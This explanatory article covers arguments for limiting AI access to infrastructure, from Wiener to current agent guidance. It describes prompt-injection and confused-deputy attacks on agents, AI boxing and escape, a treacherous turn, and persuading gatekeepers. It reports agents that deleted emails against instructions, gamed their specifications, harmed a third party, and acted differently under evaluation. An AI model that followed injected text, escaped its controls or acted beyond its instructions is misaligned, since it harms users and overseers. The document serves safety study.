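# Arguments by prominent researchers for restraint in connecting AI systems to everyday infrastructure

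## What it means to connect an AI system, and what restraint would mean

Since 1960, prominent researchers and technologists have argued for limiting what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can reach and control in everyday infrastructure, from email, bank accounts and household devices to hospitals, power stations and waterworks. A connection is any link through which an AI system can read data from another system or act on it. Restraint means deliberately withholding or narrowing such a link even though the AI system could use it. A person who favours restraint may accept a chatbot that answers questions about boilers but object to letting it run one.

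Most of the argument now concerns AI agents. An agent runs on a language model, a program that is trained on text and produces text, including instructions to other software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the loop that turns such a model into an agent. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a database, the result returns to the model as new input, and the loop repeats. Because the model itself produces only text, the words "open valve 3" move nothing unless somebody has built a tool that turns them into a command and has let the agent use it. Two copies of the same model can therefore carry quite different risks depending on what their owners have connected them to, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki,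 2026) points out.

### Access, authority and autonomy

Connecting an AI system involves three separate choices: its access (what it can read or reach), its authority (what it may change, buy, send, or switch on or off), and its autonomy (how far it acts without a person approving each step).

The vocabulary is not quite settled. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies, defines authority and autonomy separately but counts permission to read as part of authority. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses "action-space" for both the systems an agent can reach and what it can do there. Reading deserves its own term, because an AI system that can change nothing can still leak what it reads, and attackers can reach it through the material it reads.

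A large apartment block might be heated by boilers in the basement, with pumps, valves and a few hundred temperature sensors. The small computers that run this equipment are operational technology (OT), the industry's term for computers and controllers that operate physical machinery. Governments have issued separate guidance on AI in OT. Heating has long been automatic, but a thermostat may follow one fixed rule, while the AI system in this example works out which settings will keep the tenants warm on the least fuel. The owner can connect the AI system in four stages.

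| Stage | Access | Authority | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the sensors | Room temperatures, fuel use, weather forecast | None | None |
| 2. Recommends settings | The same | None: the caretaker makes every change | None: the caretaker judges each recommendation |
| 3. Adjusts within fixed limits | The same, plus the radiator controls | May set the radiator water between 50 and 70 °C | Acts without asking inside that range |
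| 4. Controls the plant alone | Every sensor and controller | May change any setting and start or stop any boiler | Acts without asking throughout |

At the first stage, the system cannot change the heating, but it can still do harm, since a log of room temperatures shows when a family is away. At the second stage, the caretaker formally holds all the authority. However, Sienicki and Sienicki observe that even a system that only produces text gains influence once people rely on its recommendations. A caretaker who has seen two hundred sensible recommendations is unlikely to study the next one closely. This habit is called automation bias, and IMDA considers it a growing problem as agents become more capable.

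The third stage depends on where the limits are placed. If the controller in the basement accepts no setting above 70 °C, the limit holds whatever the model produces. A limit that exists only in the model's instructions is much weaker, and IMDA advises organisations to build approval requirements into the system itself where they can. According to ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent goes off script*, Summer Yue, a director at Meta, told an agent only to suggest email deletions and wait for her approval. Her instruction limited the agent's autonomy but not its authority to delete, and it deleted over 200 of her emails.

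The owner can set the system's authority and autonomy separately. She could let it propose changes to any boiler but require the caretaker's approval each time, which is wide authority with almost no autonomy. Or she could let it control one radiator in the stairwell and never check on it. Larsen (2025), in *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, treats both as design choices and compares a robot vacuum cleaner, which has a fair amount of autonomy and very little authority, with a personal digital assistant, which needs far more scrutiny because it may work across many systems, read sensitive data and act in its owner's name. Researchers have published graded scales of autonomy, but a high rating means little unless one also knows what the system has authority over.

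### Three routes to harm

Public warnings tend to group different kinds of events together. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), for instance, discusses an agent that published an attack on a software engineer alongside the deletion of Yue's emails. The cause of the harm matters more than the label when deciding what to restrain, because a limit that prevents one kind of harm can be useless against another. An AI system inside a plant may make a mistake or pursue the wrong goal, an outsider may hijack an AI system that has access to the plant, or an AI system that isn't part of the plant may attack it over a network.

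American officials made similar distinctions in 2024, when the Department of Homeland Security issued guidelines for critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure endangers many people, such as power, water, transport, payments and hospitals. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* reports that the guidelines drew on risk assessments by the agencies responsible for 16 sectors. IBM's *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure* lists three categories of risk, which are failures in AI design and implementation, attacks targeting AI systems, and attacks using AI. These closely match the earlier distinctions, though "attacks targeting AI systems" also includes attempts to knock a system out of service, which don't require hijacking it.

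An AI system can cause harm without being attacked. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates because they require restarts. This is called specification gaming, in which an agent meets the literal goal but defeats its purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) has since described a real case, in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request. In the apartment block, a system told to save fuel might let the hot-water tank cool to a temperature at which *Legionella* bacteria multiply.

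The main remedy is to limit the system's authority. A tank controller that rejects any setting below 60 °C prevents the harm even if nobody foresaw the reasoning behind it. Human approval also helps if the action is rare enough for someone to think about it. Cutting the system's access to data helps much less and can backfire, since a system without readings from the tank is more likely to misjudge its state.

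Hijacking is possible because a language model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection means placing text in that material that the system wrongly treats as instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an email-monitoring agent that downloads malicious software after an attacker sends a message containing instructions. If the heating system also reads tenants' complaints, a complaint could contain an instruction to turn off the boilers.

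The six agencies also give a longer example in which a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and can then alter contracts and approve payments, a pattern security engineers call the confused deputy. The logs look normal because every action took place under a trusted identity.

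Limits on an agent's access matter as much as limits on its authority in defending against hijacking. It is tolerable for an agent to read strangers' messages, and perhaps for an agent to run boilers, but it is dangerous for the same agent to do both. Approval works only if the caretaker sees the actual command, because an attacker who controls the agent may also control its summary of what it is about to do.

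An owner's caution about AI offers almost no protection against an attack from outside. Hogan Lovells' *DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure* lists examples from the American guidelines, including autonomous malware and AI-enabled compromises of supply chains. A building whose owner has never bought an AI product is still exposed if its boilers have an internet link for remote maintenance. The defences are ordinary network security and, at the extreme, an air gap, the physical separation of a network from all outside networks. With an air gap, an engineer has to travel to the site, and a technician's laptop or memory stick can still carry malicious software across the gap. Whoever develops or runs the attacking system could also exercise restraint by limiting its tools and network access.

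These routes can combine. An external AI system could write the message that hijacks an internal agent, and an agent that pursues its owner's goal too freely may end up attacking someone else's systems. But evidence for one route does not carry over to another. For example, an assistant deleting emails is little evidence that AI can break into a power station, and AI-written malware is a poor reason to deny an assistant access to a calendar. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly complain that writers on AI catastrophe often bundle an initial failure, its spread and the collapse of safeguards into one claim, although each needs its own evidence.

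### From least privilege to no connection

Calls for restraint differ mainly in how much access they would withhold. The mildest is least privilege, the security rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. A calendar assistant breaks this rule if it can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. Hardly anyone disputes the rule in principle, but it is harder to apply to general-purpose agents, whose tasks nobody has fixed in advance. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, runs on its owner's computer, and Krebs on Security (2026) describes assistants of this type as having access to the user's files and online services and able to automate virtually any task. Such a product needs very broad access even under least privilege.

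A stronger restraint is to require human approval for consequential actions. IMDA suggests reserving approval for actions that are high-stakes or irreversible, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. A person can catch what a fixed limit missed. But IMDA concedes that continuous oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale, and that people who must approve everything tire of the alerts. Reid and colleagues add that a failure can spread through a system of agents faster than a person can step in. Approval therefore seems best suited to a small number of important decisions.

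*Careful adoption*, the guidance from six agencies, goes further. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. A company can follow such a rule and still use agents. Dayos, a Singapore automation firm whose case IMDA includes, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the lowest-risk tier, about 60% of requests, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and waits for an engineer's approval. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security and permission changes. Dayos will reconsider some of these once it has tested better safeguards in real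 use.

Some critics would apply that last condition to whole sectors, barring AI from controlling critical infrastructure until someone has shown that it is safe. This moves the burden of proof to whoever wants the connection, but leaves open what would count as proof. Testing has known weaknesses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and IMDA notes that tests of individual agents cannot predict everything that several will do together. Advocates of waiting can cite both points, but opponents can answer that a standard no test could meet amounts to a ban, and that some knowledge of safe operation comes only from operating. The six agencies take a position between these two, advising that access and autonomy be expanded in phases and reduced after failures. For the apartment block, that would mean a winter or two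 at stage two before anyone discussed stage three.

The strictest position is no connection. This can mean isolating the plant behind an air gap, or isolating the AI system so that it has no tools or network access and can only answer questions. Isolating the plant is the only measure in this range aimed directly at outside attacks. Isolating the AI system removes its direct means of acting, but people may still act on its answers, as the caretaker does at stage two.

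Another option is to use something simpler than an AI agent. The World Economic Forum would reserve agents for work where people can state the goal but not the steps, and leave fully scripted procedures to conventional automation. Much of what a heating plant does would fall into the second category.

### Why people connect systems anyway

The gains from connection are quick and easy to measure. IMDA reports that Dayos took 45 days to replace its old ticketing software with the agent and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. An AI system can check a boiler every minute of the night, which no caretaker will do, and reduce the fuel bill as the weather changes. Connection also helps people who cannot do a task themselves, such as a tenant who cannot read the display or turn the dial but can ask aloud for a warmer room. Many people never deliberately choose connection, because it comes with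 software they already use. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that suppliers were building agents into everyday office software, which brought them to non-technical users by default.

Restraint means giving up some of the benefits of connection. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted kept their customer-facing agents on narrow tasks to retain control, and lost flexibility as a result. In the apartment block, each further stage in the table saves the caretaker more time, and by stage four the owner may no longer see a reason to employ one. She then faces a shutdown cost, which is what people lose when somebody switches off an AI system they depend on. If the caretaker has retired and nobody else has learnt the valves, she would have to find someone who knows them to go back to stage two in January.

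## 1960 to 1985: the first warnings about machines in charge

In 1960, most computers did accounts and calculations, and few controlled physical equipment. The learning program that attracted the most attention played checkers. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, expected learning programs to spread from board games to weapons. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that people could lose control of a machine no cleverer than themselves if it acted faster than anyone could judge its actions and the goal they had given it differed from the one they intended.

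### Wiener on speed and purpose

Wiener accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but argued that they may understand what it did only long after it has finished, when their criticism is useless. He compared them to a driver who notices a wall too late to brake.

An off switch doesn't solve this, because the owner also has to know when to use it. Wiener's comparison was with ataxia, a disorder in which the patient's muscles work but he cannot feel what position they are in, and so cannot stand. The owner of a fast machine may likewise have full power to stop it and no information telling him that he should. (Warnings after 2021 added another difficulty, the shutdown cost.)

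His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes so many unsaleable bottles that the owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The example shows very well how the goal given to a machine can differ from the goal intended, but it illustrates speed poorly, because a weekly stock count would have revealed the problem in time to save the firm.

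Wiener's stronger example is military. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to launch missiles. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. Somebody would have to write the rules for winning those games. If the rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might win on points but sacrifice national survival, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

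Speed and purpose matter most in combination, because people can correct a slow machine that has the wrong goal, and a fast machine with exactly the right goal needs much less correction. Wiener therefore concluded that if people use a machine they cannot interrupt in time, they "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want. He did not propose a ban, but he wanted human understanding of machines to keep pace with their performance, and he rejected the assumption that adopting new powers faster is always better.

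### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written the checkers program. Wiener described such a program as scoring each possible move by weighting factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. From time to time it stops playing and calculates which weights would have best fitted its past wins, then plays on with those. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines do not have fully effective control over them.

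Samuel answered in *Science* that September. According to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out only what someone has put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He said any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

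This answers part of Wiener's article. People who lost to the checkers program did not lose control of it, because it could only choose legal moves, and learning could not change that. Wiener also compared intelligent machines to a clever Greek slave who comes to dominate his Roman master. Samuel could fairly say that his program, unlike the slave, had no wishes of its own.

But a machine can ruin the bottle factory's owner without having a will of its own. He set maximum productivity as the goal and got it. The trouble starts with what Samuel called subsidiary intentions, because a programmer can specify every rule and still fail to foresee what follows from them. Wiener had already discussed the saying that nothing comes out of a machine that people haven't put in. He objected to the conclusion many drew from it, that people can step in whenever they like. People can know where a machine's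 goal came from and still not have enough time to stop it.

Wiener had once been closer to Samuel's view. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a 1952 paper in which Wiener described the dangers of machines as merely human stupidity in material form. Samuel thought that Wiener's later fears had become almost paranoid, and that the computer's large contribution to human progress had shown them to be mostly unjustified. Yet he also noted that computers had mainly stored and processed information, and that the automatic factory Wiener imagined did not yet fully exist. Twenty years of good results from such computers are weak evidence about machines in charge of factories, let alone missiles.

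### Weizenbaum and McCarthy on tasks to withhold

Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of problems that "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines". Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that people should never delegate certain tasks, however well a machine performed them. He had worked on useful automation himself, and ben-Aaron (1985), in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, credits him with designing the first computerised banking system. In the 1960s he also wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning what people typed into questions. Some users confided in it, and some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automated treatment. These reactions led him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

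Wiener's objections would lose much of their force if machines became slower or people specified goals better, but Weizenbaum's would not. *The Lamp and the Lighthouse* (Loeb, 2021) describes him as asking whether computers should do certain things, not whether they could. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum repeated that he saw no way to set a limit on the intelligence a computer might reach. But he argued that people acquire their understanding by living among other people, and that a computer must acquire its own differently, so its intelligence would always be alien in some human matters. In his view, tasks that depend on understanding those matters should stay with people.

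Weizenbaum's main example was psychotherapy. He would have objected to a program that treated patients even if it relieved their symptoms, because he believed that treatment by a machine leads patients to see themselves as objects. He compared it to prefrontal lobotomy, brain surgery that was said to cure certain mental disorders but did terrible harm to the patient. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) presents the book as a case against giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do, and takes up its concern that people who hand over a decision stop feeling responsible for what the computer decides. For example, an official who reads a court sentence off a screen can blame the program instead of answering for the sentence as a judge would.

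In an early argument about access, Weizenbaum also said he expected large organisations, including governments, to use automatic speech recognition for snooping. He cited a 1975 newspaper report that the US National Security Agency was already using computers to sort intercepted cable and telex messages, and thought only technical limits kept it from doing the same with telephone calls. The Intercept confirmed his forecast in 2015, when it reported from documents leaked by Edward Snowden that the agency was turning recorded speech into searchable text.

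John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and led Stanford's AI laboratory, attacked Weizenbaum's book in a review called "An Unreasonable Book". He found it moralistic and incoherent, and tied it to the politics of the new left. He wrote that computers obviously should not do what nobody should do, but he saw no reason to forbid a program from giving psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum called the link to the new left an attack by association and said that McCarthy had misread most of his main points.

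The exchange that followed was more useful than the review. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) admitted that he had overstated the role of science as a source of knowledge. He also said that he knew of no psychotherapy program he would support, and that work on one was premature until researchers understood mental processes better. Both men therefore agreed that no computer should treat patients for the time being, but they disagreed about what could change that. McCarthy would have allowed a program that passed medicine's usual tests for effectiveness and side effects. Weizenbaum thought computers were too alien to treat patients, whatever the tests showed.

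McCarthy disputed the alienness itself, pointing out that people who are both deaf and blind have very different experiences from everyone else but develop a surprisingly similar view of the world. The comparison is not decisive, since deaf-blind people still have human bodies and families. His practical objection is harder to answer. Weizenbaum had called some research "obscene", and McCarthy asked how a graduate student could tell in advance whether his own work would qualify. He feared that a vague prohibition would give power over science to whoever claimed the right to interpret it.

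Others besides McCarthy found the book uneven. Lederberg, in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, saw both "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading" in it, and Sarasin (2022) still found it sweeping and contradictory. Weizenbaum's claim that patients would come to see themselves as objects is partly an empirical claim, and he offered little evidence for it. His point about responsibility holds up better, because even if a program passes every medical test, there may be nobody who feels answerable for a bad decision. But this point supports keeping a responsible person in charge more clearly than keeping computers out.

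### Parnas on software that nobody can test

By the 1980s the US government was considering a system much like the one in Wiener's military example. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, aimed to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. Computers would have to link sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit, tell warheads from decoys and assign a weapon to each warhead. A Soviet attack would leave only minutes for decisions, so people could do little once it began.

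David Parnas, a leading software engineer who had long advised the US Navy, joined the panel set up to study this software. He resigned in June 1985 and explained why in a series of short essays, which he published that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. Parnas, who did not object to military work, argued that nobody would ever have good grounds for trusting the software.

The argument starts from a difference between software and most other engineered things. If a bridge holds at 10 tonnes and at 20, engineers can be fairly confident it will hold at 15, because a small change in load produces a small change in strain. They can't make the same inference about software, because one altered digit can send a program down a completely different path, and a large program has far too many possible states to test them all. Large programs therefore become reliable mostly through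 use, as users run into errors and programmers fix them.

Missile defence allowed no such period of use. Its first realistic trial would be a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could repair a fault. Engineers could simulate only the attacks they thought of, and the Soviet Union would be trying to devise others. Soviet attacks could also destroy parts of the network during the battle, leaving the rest to work in a combination nobody had tried.

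Parnas rejected several proposed remedies. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but nobody could write a correct specification for an unknown attack. He was no more hopeful about artificial intelligence. Its rule-based programs imitated what experts seemed to do, and developers improved them by trial and error, which made their behaviour in new situations especially hard to predict.

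The remaining panel members, known as the Eastport Group, defended the project in a report that December. They agreed that a tightly centralised system would be a mistake and criticised contractors for treating software as an afterthought. They proposed many battle stations that would fight largely on their own. Engineers could then test a small group and infer how the whole system would perform, and the failure of one group would not disable the rest. Other supporters added that the shield need not be perfect, since stopping even part of an attack would save lives and might deter it.

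Parnas replied that the stations would not be as independent as this required. They would share information about the same targets, and when one failed the others would have to take over its work. He accepted that a defence could be useful without being perfect, but without realistic tests nobody could know whether it would stop nine missiles in ten or none. The United States could not rely on the defence enough to give up its own missiles, and the Soviet Union would have to build more in case it worked. Weizenbaum argued on Parnas's side at a public debate at MIT in October 1985.

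The government dropped the original plan without building it, so neither view was tested in battle. Designers had missed things before, though. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), the computer scientist Alan Borning recounts how an American warning system reported a massive missile attack in October 1960, a few weeks after Samuel's reply to Wiener. Its radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which nobody had thought to allow for. Officers had time to doubt the report, and the system had no authority to launch anything.

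The Eastport Group's proposal was a serious answer to Parnas on design, but it did not resolve his objection about testing. That objection applies to far fewer systems than its critics sometimes feared. The owner of an apartment block can try a heating controller through a mild autumn, correct it and try it again in December, because its failures are usually small and ordinary days are similar to difficult ones. The objection is much stronger for software that must work in a rare emergency. A power grid operator learns little from thousands of uneventful days about how an AI system would behave during a regional blackout.

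### Perrow on accidents that no single fault explains

Parnas was concerned with faults inside software. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that a system can fail disastrously even when each fault is minor and engineers have prepared for it. He called such accidents "normal" because they arise from the way certain systems are built, not because they are common.

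Perrow classified systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see or understand. Coupling is tight when steps follow one another quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, so a disturbance spreads before people can stop it. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so a problem in one department can wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so its operators usually know what is going wrong. Perrow placed nuclear plants, which are both complex and tightly coupled, in the most dangerous group, where failures combine unexpectedly and leave little time to work out how.

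His leading example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers were clearing a blocked filter when water apparently leaked into an air line that served the plant's instruments. The main pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started automatically, but maintenance staff had left two valves closed, so no water got through. The reactor heated up, and a relief valve opened to release the pressure, as it should have, but then failed to close.

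All this took less than 15 seconds. A light in the control room seemed to show that the relief valve had shut, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to shut. Cooling water was escaping from the reactor. A gauge made it look as if there was too much water, and the operators, who had been trained to fear overfilling, cut back the emergency supply. About half the reactor core melted before they understood what was happening.

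No single failure here would have been especially dangerous, but together they produced misleading instrument readings and left little time to respond. Perrow concluded that every additional alarm, valve or backup can prevent one accident but can also interact with other parts to cause a new one. He thought society should abandon nuclear power but keep and improve other risky technologies, such as chemical plants and air travel, whose benefits were greater or whose accidents were less catastrophic.

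In Perrow's terms, giving the heating system access to tenants' messages, fuel prices and the building's payment account makes interactions more complex, because it creates new ways for a fault in one to affect another. Letting it act without approval tightens the coupling, because it removes the pause in which a caretaker might notice a fault. Limits on access and autonomy would reduce these effects, but an approval step that takes too long could itself cause harm in an emergency.

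Perrow also thought that organisations could not manage such systems well, because complex interactions require people on the spot to use their judgement, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow central orders exactly. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts challenged this in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), a study of US Navy aircraft carriers. Planes landed within seconds of one another on a crowded deck full of fuel and weapons, yet serious accidents were rare.

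They found that crews switched between the two kinds of management. In routine work they followed the chain of command, but in busy or dangerous moments authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem. Even the most junior sailor on deck could stop flight operations if they saw a danger. Crews trained constantly, and several people checked the same critical step. Researchers found similar habits in air traffic control and at a nuclear plant.

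Three Mile Island, which Perrow used to argue that such accidents are unavoidable, gives this reply some support. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency water. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. A better organisation might have prevented the accident.

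The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the record to favour the high-reliability researchers, but found a series of near-accidents that fitted Perrow's theory better. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off instead, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

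Good organisation can evidently make such accidents rarer, but neither side has shown that it can eliminate them. Good organisation is also expensive, since a carrier's reliability depends on a large, well-practised crew with the time and authority to intervene. An owner who automates a plant to save on staff gives up much of that protection.

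## 2000 to 2020: proposals to isolate AI, and an early handover of industrial control

After 2000, a small group of philosophers and researchers worried about superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any person, whereas Wiener had worried about fast machines that were no cleverer than their owners. Nobody had built a superintelligence, but its makers would have to decide what to connect it to before they understood it well. The simplest proposal, known as boxing, was to run the system on a sealed-off computer with no link to the internet or any machinery, and to have people control what went in and what came out.

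### Chalmers on a leakproof world

The philosopher David Chalmers examined boxing, or isolating AI systems, in a talk in 2009 and a paper in 2010. According to dw2blog's *The leakproof singularity* (2009), an account of the talk, he thought simulated evolution was the most promising way to reach superintelligence and a virtual world was the safest place for it. Systems there could change their simulated surroundings without affecting the real world. People could observe them in many situations and connect them to the real world only if they turned out to be benign. Chalmers called this ideal a "leakproof singularity", where the singularity is the point at which machines start to design ever more intelligent machines.

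In the paper he concluded that nobody could achieve it. People learn nothing from a virtual world they never look at, so some information has to come out. The makers would also keep some means of releasing the system, and they would be tempted to use it, because many of the benefits depend on release. A system that could talk to them might offer to cure diseases or end poverty. Even a system that could not talk might learn enough psychology from human texts to persuade its observers, through its behavior, to let it out.

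Chalmers therefore argued that designers would have to stop information from leaking in as well as out. They should not converse with the system, give it human texts or leave clues in the virtual world about who made it. Language models do not meet this condition, because developers train them on human writing. Chalmers also thought that a superintelligence that tried to escape would almost certainly succeed, however careful its makers were.

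Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds for early systems, whose abilities might be modest enough for the barriers to hold while people studied them. If the results were good, the makers could allow limited communication, and later connect the systems to machinery and give them access to their own code. If the results were bad, they could leave the systems isolated. Chalmers was reluctant to switch them off, because he thought this would be a form of genocide if they were conscious, but he saw nothing wrong with slowing the simulation.

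### Useful answers give influence

A less elaborate proposal was to let the system answer questions and do nothing else. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had suggested the name "oracle" for such an AI. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, the paper covers physical security, the risk that the oracle manipulates the people who question it, and which questions are safe to ask. It also discusses utility indifference, which means designing a system's goals so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a particular event, such as its own shutdown.

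An oracle's answer can still change the world as soon as somebody acts on it. Suppose chemists ask for a new drug and the oracle gives them a recipe of two hundred steps. If they understood the reason for every step, they could probably have designed the drug themselves. Otherwise, they are following the recipe on trust, and the oracle influences what happens in the laboratory without being connected to the equipment. Withholding the recipe would prevent that influence, but the chemists wouldn't get the drug.

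Bostrom returned to the problem in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he treated boxing as one of several ways to limit what a system can do, as opposed to shaping what it tries to do. Another was the tripwire, a test that shuts the system down if it shows signs of dangerous behaviour. He thought such measures could help during development but could not replace giving the system acceptable goals.

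Bostrom's main objection was to watching a boxed system and releasing it if it behaved well. A benign system would behave well, but so would a harmful one that had worked out that this would get it released. He called the moment when such a system stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". If he is right, Chalmers's long period of observation could make people confident without giving them evidence that the system is safe. But the objection applies only to a system that understands it is being tested and can plan around that. People should learn much more from observing a system that lacks these abilities, which is a reason to start observing early.

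Researchers also looked for kinds of output too limited to manipulate readers much. Twenty yes-or-no answers are useful because they can identify one of about a million possibilities, and they leave far less room for persuasion than an essay does. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed an oracle that could only choose from a short list of answers. They also described one that is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer and a program checks it against what later happened. Such an oracle has no incentive to influence its readers, because it gets no reward when someone reads its answer. These designs suit forecasts and choices among known options, but they're of little use for finding new inventions.

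In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, tested whether a boxed AI could persuade a person to release it. He played the AI in private conversations, and other people played the gatekeepers who had to keep it in. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a gatekeeper who bet $20 on refusing and lost. Because the conversation was private, outsiders can't judge what persuaded the gatekeeper. The result is evidence that a determined person can talk somebody into opening the box, but weak evidence about what a trained team with strict procedures would do.

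Yudkowsky and Soares now regard the whole debate over isolating AI as quaint, because developers never tried to keep their most capable systems in a box. They write that a fully isolated AI is "safe, but useless", and that companies make more money from AI that can read email and use the web. This fairly describes the main commercial products, which companies began connecting to the web and to other software in the early 2020s. Developers still isolate systems in closed environments for testing, although agents escaped from some of these environments in 2026.

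They also argue that isolation would not have worked. If an AI may speak only to one person, whom they call Alice, and she carries out plans she doesn't understand, the AI is acting through her. In their view, isolation stops protecting people once they let the AI affect the world at all. This argument is persuasive for a superintelligence that people want to use for inventions they cannot check. It is much less persuasive for a system whose only output is a number between 50 and 70 that sets the temperature of the radiator water, because an engineer can work out in advance the worst that system could do.

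### Schneier on things that should stay unconnected

Companies were connecting millions of everyday devices to the internet while philosophers discussed how to isolate a hypothetical AI. Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer and computer security writer, objected to this in "Click Here to Kill Everyone", a January 2017 essay in *New York* magazine that he expanded into a book, *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, the following year. His argument doesn't depend on any machine being intelligent. Sensors collect information about the world, computers use it to select actions, and locks, motors and valves carry them out. Schneier saw these parts as forming a single robot the size of the world that nobody had planned and nobody controlled.

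Security engineers distinguish the confidentiality of data from its integrity (nobody has altered it) and its availability (people can use it when they need it). Most famous attacks had breached confidentiality, for example by stealing credit card numbers. Schneier argued that integrity and availability matter more once computers control physical things. A driver may dislike a stranger knowing where her car is, but a stranger who can disable its brakes is much worse. Software also lets one attack work many times. A burglar has to pick each lock separately, but someone who finds a flaw in a connected lock may be able to open every lock of that model.

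He used an attack in October 2016 to explain why the market had not solved this. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, malicious software called Mirai infected video surveillance equipment and home routers. The attackers used these devices to overwhelm Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, causing outages of roughly two hours at services including PayPal, GitHub and the BBC.

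The owners of the cameras had little reason to care, because their cameras still worked and they didn't know the victims. The manufacturers had already been paid. Economists call harm that falls on neither buyer nor seller an externality, and Schneier compared it to pollution. Informing shoppers better would not remove it, because they would still gain little by paying more to protect a stranger's website.

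Schneier wanted governments to set security standards, make manufacturers liable for harm and create an agency with the necessary expertise. He also argued that people should leave a system unconnected if engineers cannot make it secure enough for what it can physically do. He expected connection to peak fairly soon, after which people would decide case by case what was worth connecting. That has not happened so far, and companies went on to connect language models to many of the same systems.

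The market failure supports rules for manufacturers more directly than it supports disconnection. If camera makers were liable for the damage, they might build safer cameras, and people could keep them connected. Disconnection can also leave software flaws unrepaired, because the link that attackers use is often the one that delivers software updates. Schneier's case against connecting devices is therefore strongest for equipment whose failure could kill people and whose connection adds only a little convenience.

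In February 2018, researchers from institutions including Oxford, Cambridge, Yale and OpenAI described how attackers could exploit AI in a report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. TechRadar's *Researchers warn that AI could turn self-driving cars, drones into weapons* summarises the report's main examples of physical harm. An attacker might change a few pixels in the image of a stop sign, too few for a person to notice, and cause a company's whole fleet of self-driving cars to ignore it. Someone with little skill might use AI to direct a small swarm of drones, which would previously have needed several trained pilots.

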